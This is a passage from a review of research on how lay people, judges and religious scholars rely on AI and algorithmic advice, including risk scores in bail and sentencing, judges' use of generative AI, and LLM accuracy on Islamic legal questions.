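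Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66) and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, but not necessarily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. More trusting participants likewise scored higher when the chatbot was right and lower when it was wrong. If a tool is usually right, a friendly tone could increase the number of correct decisions, but it would also make the tool's errors harder to catch.

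The stakes were also low, at ten pence per question, and many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. Patients worried about a diagnosis might check more.

### Overconfidence

People who feel sure of an answer have no reason to check it with someone else. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who use ChatGPT know how well they are doing. In the first study, 246 Americans used GPT-4o on 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. They got about 13 right on average, roughly three more than an earlier sample of people without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four.

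A second study, with 452 people, found the same pattern. It included its own group without AI and paid participants for judging their performance accurately. Without AI, the weakest performers on such tests usually overestimate themselves the most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, that difference disappeared, and weak and strong performers alike overestimated themselves.

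Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes some of this overestimation to shallow use. Most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and they often pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. The first study's set-up may have encouraged this, because participants had to send at least one prompt per problem and the page had a button for copying the problem to paste into the chat.

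Fernandes and colleagues found that participants who rated their own AI literacy more highly were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. Yazan and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's answers instead, and found that those with higher "chatbot literacy" more often reached the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and were not significantly less accurate when it was right. Both findings can be true, because a person can catch more errors than average and still wrongly believe they caught them all. The studies also used different measures of literacy. Yazan and colleagues asked how familiar people were with seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", while Fernandes and colleagues used 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use.

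Both studies gave the literacy questionnaire after the task, so people who thought they had done well may have rated themselves as more literate. Both also measured the literacy people already had, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a lesson.

Overconfidence may also depend on what people are judging. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and on average they guessed too low. The underestimate was 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant, but the five groups did not differ significantly. Predicting a test score is different from estimating how many problems one has just solved with ChatGPT, so this result narrows the scope of the Aalto finding but does not contradict it.

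### Legal advice

Lay people also ask AI about the law. In a survey by Seabrooke and colleagues, 45% of participants said they were likely to use an LLM for legal advice. The share ranged from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), which cites that survey, tested whether people would act on such advice. The researchers got one answer from ChatGPT and one from a lawyer to each of 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real posts in an online forum. Participants saw nine answers of each kind and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

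| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to the lawyers' by about half a point when the source was hidden, and by about a quarter of a point when the experiment was repeated. When the source was shown, the difference was no longer significant. ChatGPT's advice scored no lower when it was labelled "LLM". The lawyers' advice scored higher when people knew who had written it, although the evidence that labelling changed the preference was weak. In a third experiment, 110 people told the two kinds of text apart better than chance. Schneiders and colleagues discuss whether the complexity of the language might explain the preference.

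Recognising who wrote a text does little to help a reader judge whether it is right. In one question, the council had refused a homeowner permission to put up a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless special rules apply, as in a conservation area. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up the right to put up the fence without knowing they had it.

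The ratings suggest that lay people don't automatically prefer a lawyer's answer, even when they know a lawyer wrote it. But they show willingness to act on advice about other people's problems, which is weaker evidence than a decision in one's own case. They also don't measure over-reliance, which would require separating sound answers from unsound ones.

### When people discount AI advice

"Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, and "algorithm appreciation" is the opposite tendency. Schneiders and colleagues review evidence for both. Logg and colleagues found that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm, in tasks that included numerical estimates, forecasts and judgements of romantic attraction. Klingbeil and colleagues' result fits that pattern. But Reis and colleagues found that people considered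 medical advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, even with a physician supervising. In a study of 1,183 people by Riedl and colleagues, participants preferred a human doctor to a doctor assisted by AI, and preferred either to AI alone. Bigman and Gray found a general aversion to machines making moral decisions, mainly because people believe machines lack minds that can think and feel.

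The type of task explains part of this disagreement. People seem readier to accept an algorithm's estimate or forecast than to let it decide about their health or a moral question. Within medicine, Miles and colleagues found that chatbots may suit embarrassing health problems, where anonymity helps, but that people like them less for severe ones. The result on romantic attraction shows that whether a question is objective or subjective does not fully explain people's preferences.

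The studies also measure different things. Someone may prefer a doctor in a survey and still follow a chatbot's advice when no doctor is available. When advice is labelled, people's ratings may not reflect what they think of the advice itself. Ayers and colleagues found that evaluators often preferred chatbot answers to physicians' answers from a public forum for their quality and empathy, and Schneiders' participants preferred ChatGPT's unlabelled legal advice. People can therefore dislike the idea of AI advice and still find a particular answer convincing.

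Under-reliance can do harm, as Berger and colleagues' reanalysis showed. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer. Rejecting its answers helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right, and slightly lowered their accuracy overall. However, participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

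Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?*, noted that researchers had not settled whether wrong advice discourages people from using a system or whether they follow it blindly. The answer may depend on whether people notice the errors. The lay people who largely ignored von Felten and colleagues' skewed screening tool may have found its repeated dengue verdicts suspicious. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy and their agreement with the chatbot did not differ significantly according to whether it had got their first question right. The researchers did not tell participants the correct answers between questions, so many would never have learned of an early mistake. People may therefore stop using a tool that is often right if its errors are obvious, but keep using an LLM whose errors are plausible.

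## How do judges respond to risk scores and generative AI?

American judges were using risk scores long before LLMs appeared. Virginia introduced one for sentencing in 2003, and *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 11 states, plus 178 counties elsewhere, that use algorithms to assess criminal risk. Court records show what the judge decided and often what the defendant did next, so researchers can study these scores in real cases. The evidence on judges and generative AI is newer and more limited, and consists mostly of judges' self-reports.

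### What the judge sees

A risk score uses a few facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to do something such as miss a court date or commit another crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score used in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime on six-level scales, and gives a yes/no flag for violent crime.

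A fixed formula then converts these ratings into one recommendation, taking into account local considerations such as the county's resources and tolerance for risk. In Dane County, the recommendation is either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. It therefore includes a policy choice as well as a prediction. A judge may accept that a defendant has a 25% chance of committing another crime and still disagree that 25% is enough to justify cash bail.

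Judges could probably benefit from risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, describes a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In simulations, following the algorithm could reduce crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or incarceration by up to 41.9%. These gains depend on judges following the algorithm's recommendations, which they often don't do.

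### The Dane County trial

The trial covered 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge received the PSA in a random half of them and decided the rest without it. The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with the judge's decision in both groups. The percentages below come from the case counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
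|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing it. Showing the PSA raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). It barely changed how many defendants had to post cash bail, although it may have changed which ones. When the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation, the recommendation was usually harsher.

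Measuring whether the decisions became more accurate is harder. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, which appears in court records. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime on a signature bond, but nobody can observe what that person would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

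Randomisation offers a way round it. Apart from chance differences, both halves of the trial contain the same share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of those defendants gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive. If the judge gives correct signature bonds to 60 defendants in every 100 without the PSA and 62 with it, false positives must have fallen by 2 in every 100. The total number of false positives remains unknown, but the change does not:

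Change in false positives = −(change in signature bonds given to defendants who then behave well)

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime. Following the PSA in every case would have produced more false positives than the judge's decisions did. The researchers also gave the same facts to Meta's LLM, Llama 3, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

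How much worse the PSA was depends on how one weighs the two mistakes. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge working alone only if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime the threshold is 0.35, so the data clearly favour the judge even if one considers a violent crime 2.8 times as bad as an unnecessary bail. The data did not clearly favour the PSA at any weighting the researchers tried.

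These are interim results from a single county. The judge saw the PSA in half of the cases and may have learned roughly what it would recommend in the others, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. The trial is still the best evidence available on how a score changes a judge's decisions, because chance alone determined when the judge saw the score.

### Recommendations in Kentucky and Virginia

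*Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) outlines how Kentucky's records can be used to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges saw a risk score in each bail case but no recommendation. From that month, they also received a recommendation, but only when the score fell below a cut-off. The prediction had not changed, so any sudden shift in decisions below the cut-off, compared with those above it, probably came from the recommendation.

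Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, even though the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the official recommendation was to release.

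That effect is much larger than the one in Dane County, but the two figures measure different things. Albright's figure is for marginal cases, in which a small push can change the result, while the Dane County figure averages over all cases, including many in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway. Albright's figure also shows only that judges moved towards the recommendation, not whether they moved in the right cases.

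Virginia uses its risk score in sentencing, to recommend alternatives to prison or jail for people at low risk. *Man and machine* summarises a 2024 study of the score by Stevenson and Doleac. The study's simulation suggests that if judges had followed every such recommendation, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. In practice judges often overrode the score. Its influence shrank over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually getting into the habit of accepting the score.

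Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when Virginia's judges departed from the score. Only race was associated with harsher sentences, specifically for Black defendants. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a similar result from more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in the state. Judges who relied on the scores imposed markedly less jail time, but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Both studies used existing records, which omit things judges know about defendants, so the racial gap may partly reflect differences that the researchers could not measure. But a score that treats two people alike does not prevent unequal sentences if judges override it more readily for one of them.

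Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies in 2019 and found that the use of risk scores was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and slightly lower odds of reoffending (0.85). More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the overall evidence as weak.

*Man and machine* concludes that the research gives no sign of over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias in court. The evidence supports the narrower claim that judges do not defer to scores wholesale. Most of these studies measured how often judges accepted advice, not how often they accepted wrong advice. In Dane County, the judge followed more of the PSA's recommendations for cash bail after seeing them but became no more accurate. This could easily happen if the judge accepted more good recommendations and more bad ones.

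### Does it help when judges override a score?

Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would miss court or commit a crime. A judge overrides it and detains 10 of the 100. Choosing ten at random would catch 2 of the 20 on average and detain 8 people needlessly. If the judge's ten include 6 of the 20, the judge has noticed something useful that the score leaves out. If they include only 2, the judge has done no better than chance. A tougher test is to compare the judge's ten with the ten the score rated riskiest.

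To make such a comparison with real cases, researchers need to know what detained defendants would have done if released. They can estimate this where courts assign cases to judges at random. Each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, and lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendants strict judges detain. How those people behave after release indicates what the strict judges' detainees would have done. The method provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain, so researchers have to make assumptions about them.

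Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this approach to bail decisions in an American city from October 2016 onwards. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to *Man and machine*, the study covered 62 judges, so only about six outperformed the algorithm.

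To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use. The better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The others were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges put weight on the details that mattered. With so few judges, this evidence is only suggestive, but evidence of working professionals telling right advice from wrong is rare. Instructing all 62 judges to override less would probably have improved most of their decisions but worsened those of the best six.

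Dane County seems to show the opposite, since the judge there was more accurate than the score. The two algorithms may differ in quality, and *Man and machine* warns that results like these can reflect the particular instrument. The studies also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared all of the judge's decisions with all of the PSA's, while Angelova and colleagues looked at overrides and compared judges with one another. A finding that judges outperform algorithms, or the reverse, therefore shouldn't be applied to another court without a new test.

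Public pressure can also change how often judges override a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three economists, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct before trial changed little. This fits Albright's suggestion about liability. Judges seem to follow the algorithm more when they may need to defend a decision, whether or not the algorithm is right.

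### Generative AI in chambers

The best survey of judges' use of generative AI is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges, and 112 replied. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17.0% weekly. Westlaw's AI research features were the most common (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

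Judges mainly used these tools for legal research (30.0%) and document review (15.5%). Fewer used AI to inform decisions (4.5%) or to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases (1.8%), and two judges (1.8%) ticked "make decisions". Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, and 39.8% said that others in chambers used AI for legal research. That figure may be too low, because several judges commented that they didn't know what their staff used.

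Some judges gave inconsistent answers. When asked what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges may have left something out by mistake or used AI too rarely to count it. The questionnaire also did not define AI, so some judges may not have counted the AI features in a familiar legal database.

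Non-response is a bigger problem. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 9 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error and assumes that the judges who replied resemble those who didn't. The true share of the sample who had ever used AI at work would be 14% if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used it, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where the true share falls between them. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, while those who use it quietly may have preferred not to, even with a promise of confidentiality. The response rate also varied by court, from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, only six of whom replied.

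Judges also differ on whether their staff may use AI. A third permit it (25.9%) or permit and encourage it (7.4%), while 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. In practice, many judges with different official policies set similar limits, allowing AI for research and summaries but not for reasoning or writing. For example, one judge who "permits and encourages" AI bans staff from using it to generate the content of orders, and one who "formally prohibits" it lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research.

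When surveyed, 38.9% of the judges recalled the court administration offering them AI training, and about three quarters of those had attended. Another 15.7% weren't sure whether it had been offered. Attendance was 40.0% among magistrate judges and 16.7% among district judges. Several judges asked for training in their comments. One who threatens to fire staff for using AI would consider allowing it if the team learned to use it judiciously. The survey recorded attendance but did not test what judges had learned.

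The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports American state courts, helped to organise 13 one-hour interviews with judges in October and November 2025. Its summary, *Judicial use of generative AI*, covers state and federal judges in ten states, from trial judges to chief justices, all of them early adopters. They named saving time as the main benefit, for instance on repetitive administrative tasks, and some used AI to make drafts more readable or to summarise rulings for the public. Their worries included invented cases, confidential documents, public distrust, and young lawyers who never learn to do the work themselves.

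All 13 judges insisted that they must remain "the deciders", but the interviews cannot show whether they do in practice. A judge can make every final decision and still accept a wrong summary of the evidence behind it. Early adopters are also likely to be more enthusiastic than most of their colleagues, and perhaps more aware of the risks.

Judges can check some uses of generative AI more easily than others. In Judicature, a journal for judges, one judge describes trying it for finding exhibits, summarising testimony and drafting a rough opinion. Court filing systems rely on keyword searches, which miss some relevant documents and return many irrelevant ones, and scanned pages may not be searchable. A judge who opens an exhibit will see whether the AI tool found the right one. But if the tool leaves an important passage out of a summary of testimony, the judge may have to read the whole transcript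 to notice, and the summary was meant to save that work.

### When AI errors reach court orders

Some of these errors have already ended up in court orders. In 2025, two judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI tools to help draft orders that later turned out to contain errors, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. The judge's review was therefore a second check on a colleague's draft. Judges who don't know that AI helped with a draft have little reason to look up cases cited by a clerk they trust.

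Some judges in the federal survey reported near misses. One judge's clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. The clerk had already researched the question and would probably have spotted the fake cases quickly. The false witness could be harder to catch, because one invented name among real ones looks normal to anyone who wasn't at the trial.

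Workload makes such checks less likely. One judge, who handles between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, admitted being unlikely to notice invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless opposing counsel pointed them out. Banning AI in chambers doesn't address this problem, because the errors are in briefs that lawyers submit.

The most common rule in judges' comments is that staff must independently verify anything an AI tool produces, and in one judge's chambers citing an invented case is grounds for dismissal. Another judge let clerks try CoCounsel, a legal AI tool, then banned AI for case research and decisions after the team agreed that the risks outweighed the benefits. A third had not explored the technology further because of reports that judges had put AI errors into opinions. Such caution might prevent an embarrassing order, but it also rules out uses in which mistakes would be easy to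 catch, so whether it is sensible depends on the task.

Several judges trusted legal research products, and one wanted to use the AI in Lexis or Westlaw "because I can trust them to find real cases". Access to a database of real judgments makes invented ones less likely, but Jaitley and colleagues point out that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a case decided, are harder to eliminate. A clerk who checks only that each case exists would miss these errors.

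### Do AI drafts sway judges?

Judges who read a draft before forming a view could anchor on it, meaning they stay close to the first answer they see. To measure this, researchers could give some judges an LLM's draft that reaches the wrong result, give others a sound draft or none, and compare their decisions. No published laboratory experiment appears to have done this with judges. The large field trial of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for trial judges in Pakistan, studied how access and training affected judges' work in real courts.

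The closest experimental evidence comes from three survey experiments that Kennedy and colleagues ran in October and November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The 1,019 participants had worked in law enforcement or law, and some were judges. They made a decision about a case with advice from either an algorithm or a human source. When predicting future offences, they gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When deciding on warrants, they relied more on a facial recognition algorithm than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. When sentencing, they gave the algorithm's advice about as much weight as a judge's, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's.

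The same people expressed scepticism about algorithms when asked directly, so judges' stated worries about AI may be a poor guide to how they respond to its recommendations. But the experiments measured how much weight people gave to advice from different sources, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. Judges were also only part of the sample, which included police officers and paralegals.

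Laboratory studies with lay people have found weaker effects. *Man and machine* cites one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Kennedy and colleagues instead compared algorithms with other advisers, and people can prefer an algorithm to a colleague while still mostly sticking to their own opinion.

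Other experiments compare judges with LLMs but don't let the judges see the LLM's answer. *Judge AI* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Judges who received GPT-4o's advice in such a case would probably disagree with it often, and there would be no established correct answer to check against.

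*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The LLMs' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, on the grounds that the average is the best available benchmark. That reading is generous, because anyone who always gives a middling sentence will be closer to the average than most individual judges, and if the judges share a bias, so will their average.

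In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn that judges may rely on LLMs uncritically. They discuss two opinions by Judge Newsom, an American appeals judge who has experimented with LLMs. Their essay makes an argument about how to design such tools and includes no experiment of its own.

The research on risk scores may not predict what judges will do with LLM drafts. Judges have to give reasons for their decisions whether or not they follow a risk score, so disagreeing with one takes little extra work. A draft opinion already contains the decision and the reasons, so a judge who disagrees has to write new ones. That extra work could make judges more likely to accept a draft than a score, particularly when they have thousands of other cases waiting.

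## What is known about religious scholars and believers who use AI for advice?

Unlike a judge's order, a fatwa is generally not binding, so people follow it because they trust the mufti who gave it. Many Muslims now ask chatbots the questions they would ask a mufti, and fatwa offices and churches are working out how far their own staff may use AI. Researchers have tested LLMs on religious questions in some detail, and pollsters have asked American pastors and believers what they think of AI. Much less is known about what religious scholars do when an AI tool gives them wrong advice.

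### How a mufti reaches a fatwa

Suppose a man tells a mufti that he shouted "you are divorced" at his wife during a quarrel, and asks whether the marriage is over. The mufti first has to find out what happened, including the husband's exact words and what he meant by them. *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, an article from Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar Al-Ifta, notes that divorce investigations require input from both spouses. The mufti then gathers the relevant verses of the Quran, hadiths (reports of what the Prophet said or did) and opinions of earlier jurists. Each hadith comes with a list of the people who passed it on, called a chain of transmission, which scholars examine to judge whether the report is reliable. Schools of Islamic law can reach different rulings from the same texts, so the mufti also has to weigh their opinions before applying one to this couple.

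The answer to a religious question can change with custom. *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, from Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, quotes the medieval jurist al-Qarafi, who considered it ignorant to keep applying a custom-based ruling after the custom has changed. Muftis are also personally answerable. Dar al-Ifta requires them to be legally accountable Muslims who are honest, of sound mind and able to derive rulings.

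AI could help with some of this work. al-Sharif (2026), in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article on the website of Jordan's Ifta Department, lists five such tasks:

- collecting jurists' opinions
- indexing the evidence for them
- helping to define exactly what scholars disagree about in recurring cases
- archiving and analysing earlier fatwas
- supporting the institutional work of fatwa offices

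He reserves the rest for a qualified jurist, including checking that a ruling's legal basis is present in the case and weighing the consequences for the people involved.

This division is hard to maintain because a mufti who relies on the tool to collect opinions can weigh only the ones it finds. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test, FiqhQA, which asked LLMs for the four main Sunni schools' rulings on worship. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 56% right for the Hanafi school but only 37% for the Maliki school. A mufti who used such a model to collect all four schools' opinions would probably get a less accurate account of the Maliki position than of the Hanafi one. A mufti who didn't know the Maliki school well would find this hard to notice.

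### What religious bodies permit

Dar al-Ifta has ruled that relying on AI applications to obtain a fatwa is impermissible. Some of its reasons concern accuracy. The applications' answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and the applications lack a sound method for deriving rulings or choosing sources. Better models could weaken that objection. Other reasons concern what a fatwa is. The applications cannot match a mufti's ability to take account of time, place and the questioner's circumstances, and they are not accountable Muslims, which greater accuracy would not change.

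The person who asked for this ruling often used AI applications to look up Islamic rulings. Dar al-Ifta's answer does not discuss muftis who use AI for research, which is al-Sharif's main subject. Al-Sharif would allow this if the mufti directly supervises the AI and critically reviews every output. He advises against using AI on major new problems, except to understand the facts, and wants muftis to make clear to the questioner that the fatwa is a human product. He does not consider it permissible to delegate the fatwa to a machine. His article is his own work, not a formal ruling by the Jordanian department, but it is compatible with Dar al-Ifta's ruling in Egypt.

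According to iAfrica, Dar al-Ifta has also prohibited relying "independently or entirely" on AI-generated interpretations of the Quran, because they may contain errors and unverified material and no scholar oversees them. Dar al-Ifta refers readers to recognised commentaries and qualified scholars instead.

None of this is a rejection of technology. Dar al-Ifta launched a mobile app, FatwaPro, in June 2022 and had handled 6,740 fatwas through it by mid-2025, including 3,470 issued in 2024. More than 60% of recent questions concerned family matters. Dar al-Ifta describes the app as part of its use of AI but does not explain what the AI does, so these figures show demand for online fatwas, not necessarily for automated ones.

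Dubai went further by experimenting with AI-generated fatwas. Pimentel reports in *Chat GPMufti*, an article for the American think tank CSIS, that the emirate's Islamic affairs department set up a "Virtual Ifta" programme for this purpose in 2019. The government ended it within two years as it turned to business uses of AI. Pimentel gives no figures on how accurate the answers were or how many people used the programme, so its closure is not evidence that it failed at its task.

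In Iran, the Qom Seminary, the largest Shia institution in the world, has a partnership with the city's leading AI research centre. Religious leaders there describe AI as another tool for scholars, although others are more critical. Pimentel also reports that Egypt's minister of religious endowments had AI write a sermon and rated it 8 out of 10. The cabinet's media centre then denied rumours that AI would replace the imams who write Friday sermons.

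Protestant churches have no single authority that could issue such a ruling, and each denomination's confession of faith binds only the churches that adopt it. Christian Today's *Most pastors are using AI despite some concerns* reports that most church leaders in one American survey thought it important for churches to set policies on AI. Many pastors would draw a line much like al-Sharif's. When the polling company Barna asked pastors about contested passages of scripture, 60% wanted AI to explain all the major interpretations without choosing one, according to Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology*. Only 10% wanted it to choose, and 5% rejected any use of AI for this purpose.

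### How accurate are LLMs on religious questions?

Inheritance is the part of Islamic law where a model's answers are easiest to mark, because the rules assign fixed shares to many relatives. If a man leaves a wife, one son and one daughter, the only correct answer gives the wife one eighth of the estate after debts and bequests, the son 14/24 and the daughter 7/24. The children divide what is left after the wife's share, and the son receives twice as much as the daughter.

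The best models do well on multiple-choice questions about Islamic inheritance. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested seven LLMs on 1,000 of them. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 got more than 90% right, while ALLaM, Fanar, LLaMA and Mistral scored below 50%, even though ALLaM and Fanar specialise in Arabic. AlDahoul (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, had three models vote on each answer and reached 92.7% at best, which leaves about one in 14 wrong. Multiple choice is also easier than the task a family would set, because the possible answers are supplied. *MAWARITH* (2026) therefore requires models to show their reasoning and calculate every heir's share.

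In *IslamicTurathBench*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of learning, with 3,465 questions from 35 works of Islamic scholarship in seven fields. They also gave 148 of the questions to three professors of Islamic studies. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for open answers.

| | Three professors | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.870 |
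| Questions about a supplied passage | 0.632 | 0.928 | 0.917 |
| Open questions answered from memory | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.667 |
| All 148 questions | 0.754 | 0.900 | 0.818 |

Gemini 3 Pro's lead came mostly from questions about a supplied passage. On open questions without a passage, which are closer to what a believer would type into a chatbot, it scored barely higher than the professors, and GPT-5.1 scored lower than they did. The professors also had to answer without reference works, even outside their specialisms, whereas a mufti can look things up. Google's models may have had a small advantage, because a researcher used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft candidate questions and other Gemini models helped to grade the open answers.

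Two systems built for Islamic questions, Fanar-Sadiq and Islamic-RAG, each scored about 0.75 on the full test, compared with 0.89 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.1. The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. When GPT-5.1 answered open questions from memory, its average confidence exceeded the average quality of its answers by about 25 percentage points.

Elmahjub and colleagues report worse results for Islamic law. They asked nine LLMs, none with access to documents, 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts and seven Sunni and Shia schools. The best model answered 67.65% correctly and hallucinated in 21.25% of its answers. Several others answered less than 35% correctly and hallucinated in more than 55% of their answers.

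The models did worst on questions of moderate difficulty that need exact knowledge, such as listing the conditions of a contract, where hallucination rates reached 73%. They did better on questions that human experts consider harder, such as applying a rule by analogy, where general knowledge and long explanations help more. A mufti who tried a model on a few difficult problems and was impressed by its reasoning could therefore easily overestimate its accuracy on the simple lists.

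Models also made errors when a question contained a false premise, such as asking why a school requires something it doesn't. Six of the nine models accepted the premise more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86.27% of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt, a common way to improve answers, raised accuracy by more than one percentage point for only two models and made acceptance of false premises slightly more common. Teaching muftis to write better prompts might therefore achieve little if the model does not know the texts.

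A model can also decline to answer. In FiqhQA, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 46% in English and 28% in Arabic, but often gave confident wrong answers. Gemini declined 90% of the questions and got 1% wrong, which makes it nearly useless as a reference but much safer for a believer who cannot check its answers.

*Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* compared GPT-4o with human muftis. It turned 14 published fatwas on yoga into questions and judged GPT-4o correct on six. The errors tended to be too permissive. Answers were marked partly on whether they kept the original ruling. Where muftis disagree, an answer that departs from one fatwa may agree with another, so the eight failures may not all be errors in the way that a wrong inheritance share would be.

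Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, studied the answers that ordinary users in Australia and the United Kingdom received from AI tools of their choice. Many answers attributed a hadith to a well-known collection without giving its number, or mentioned differing scholarly opinions without naming any scholars, which would make them hard to check. Answers also sometimes depended on the tool. On whether Islam allows music, answers from ChatGPT and Gemini more often described it as permissible under conditions, while DeepSeek's tended to describe it as prohibited. Akbar and colleagues give few counts, so their study is better evidence of the kinds of problems that occur than of how often they occur.

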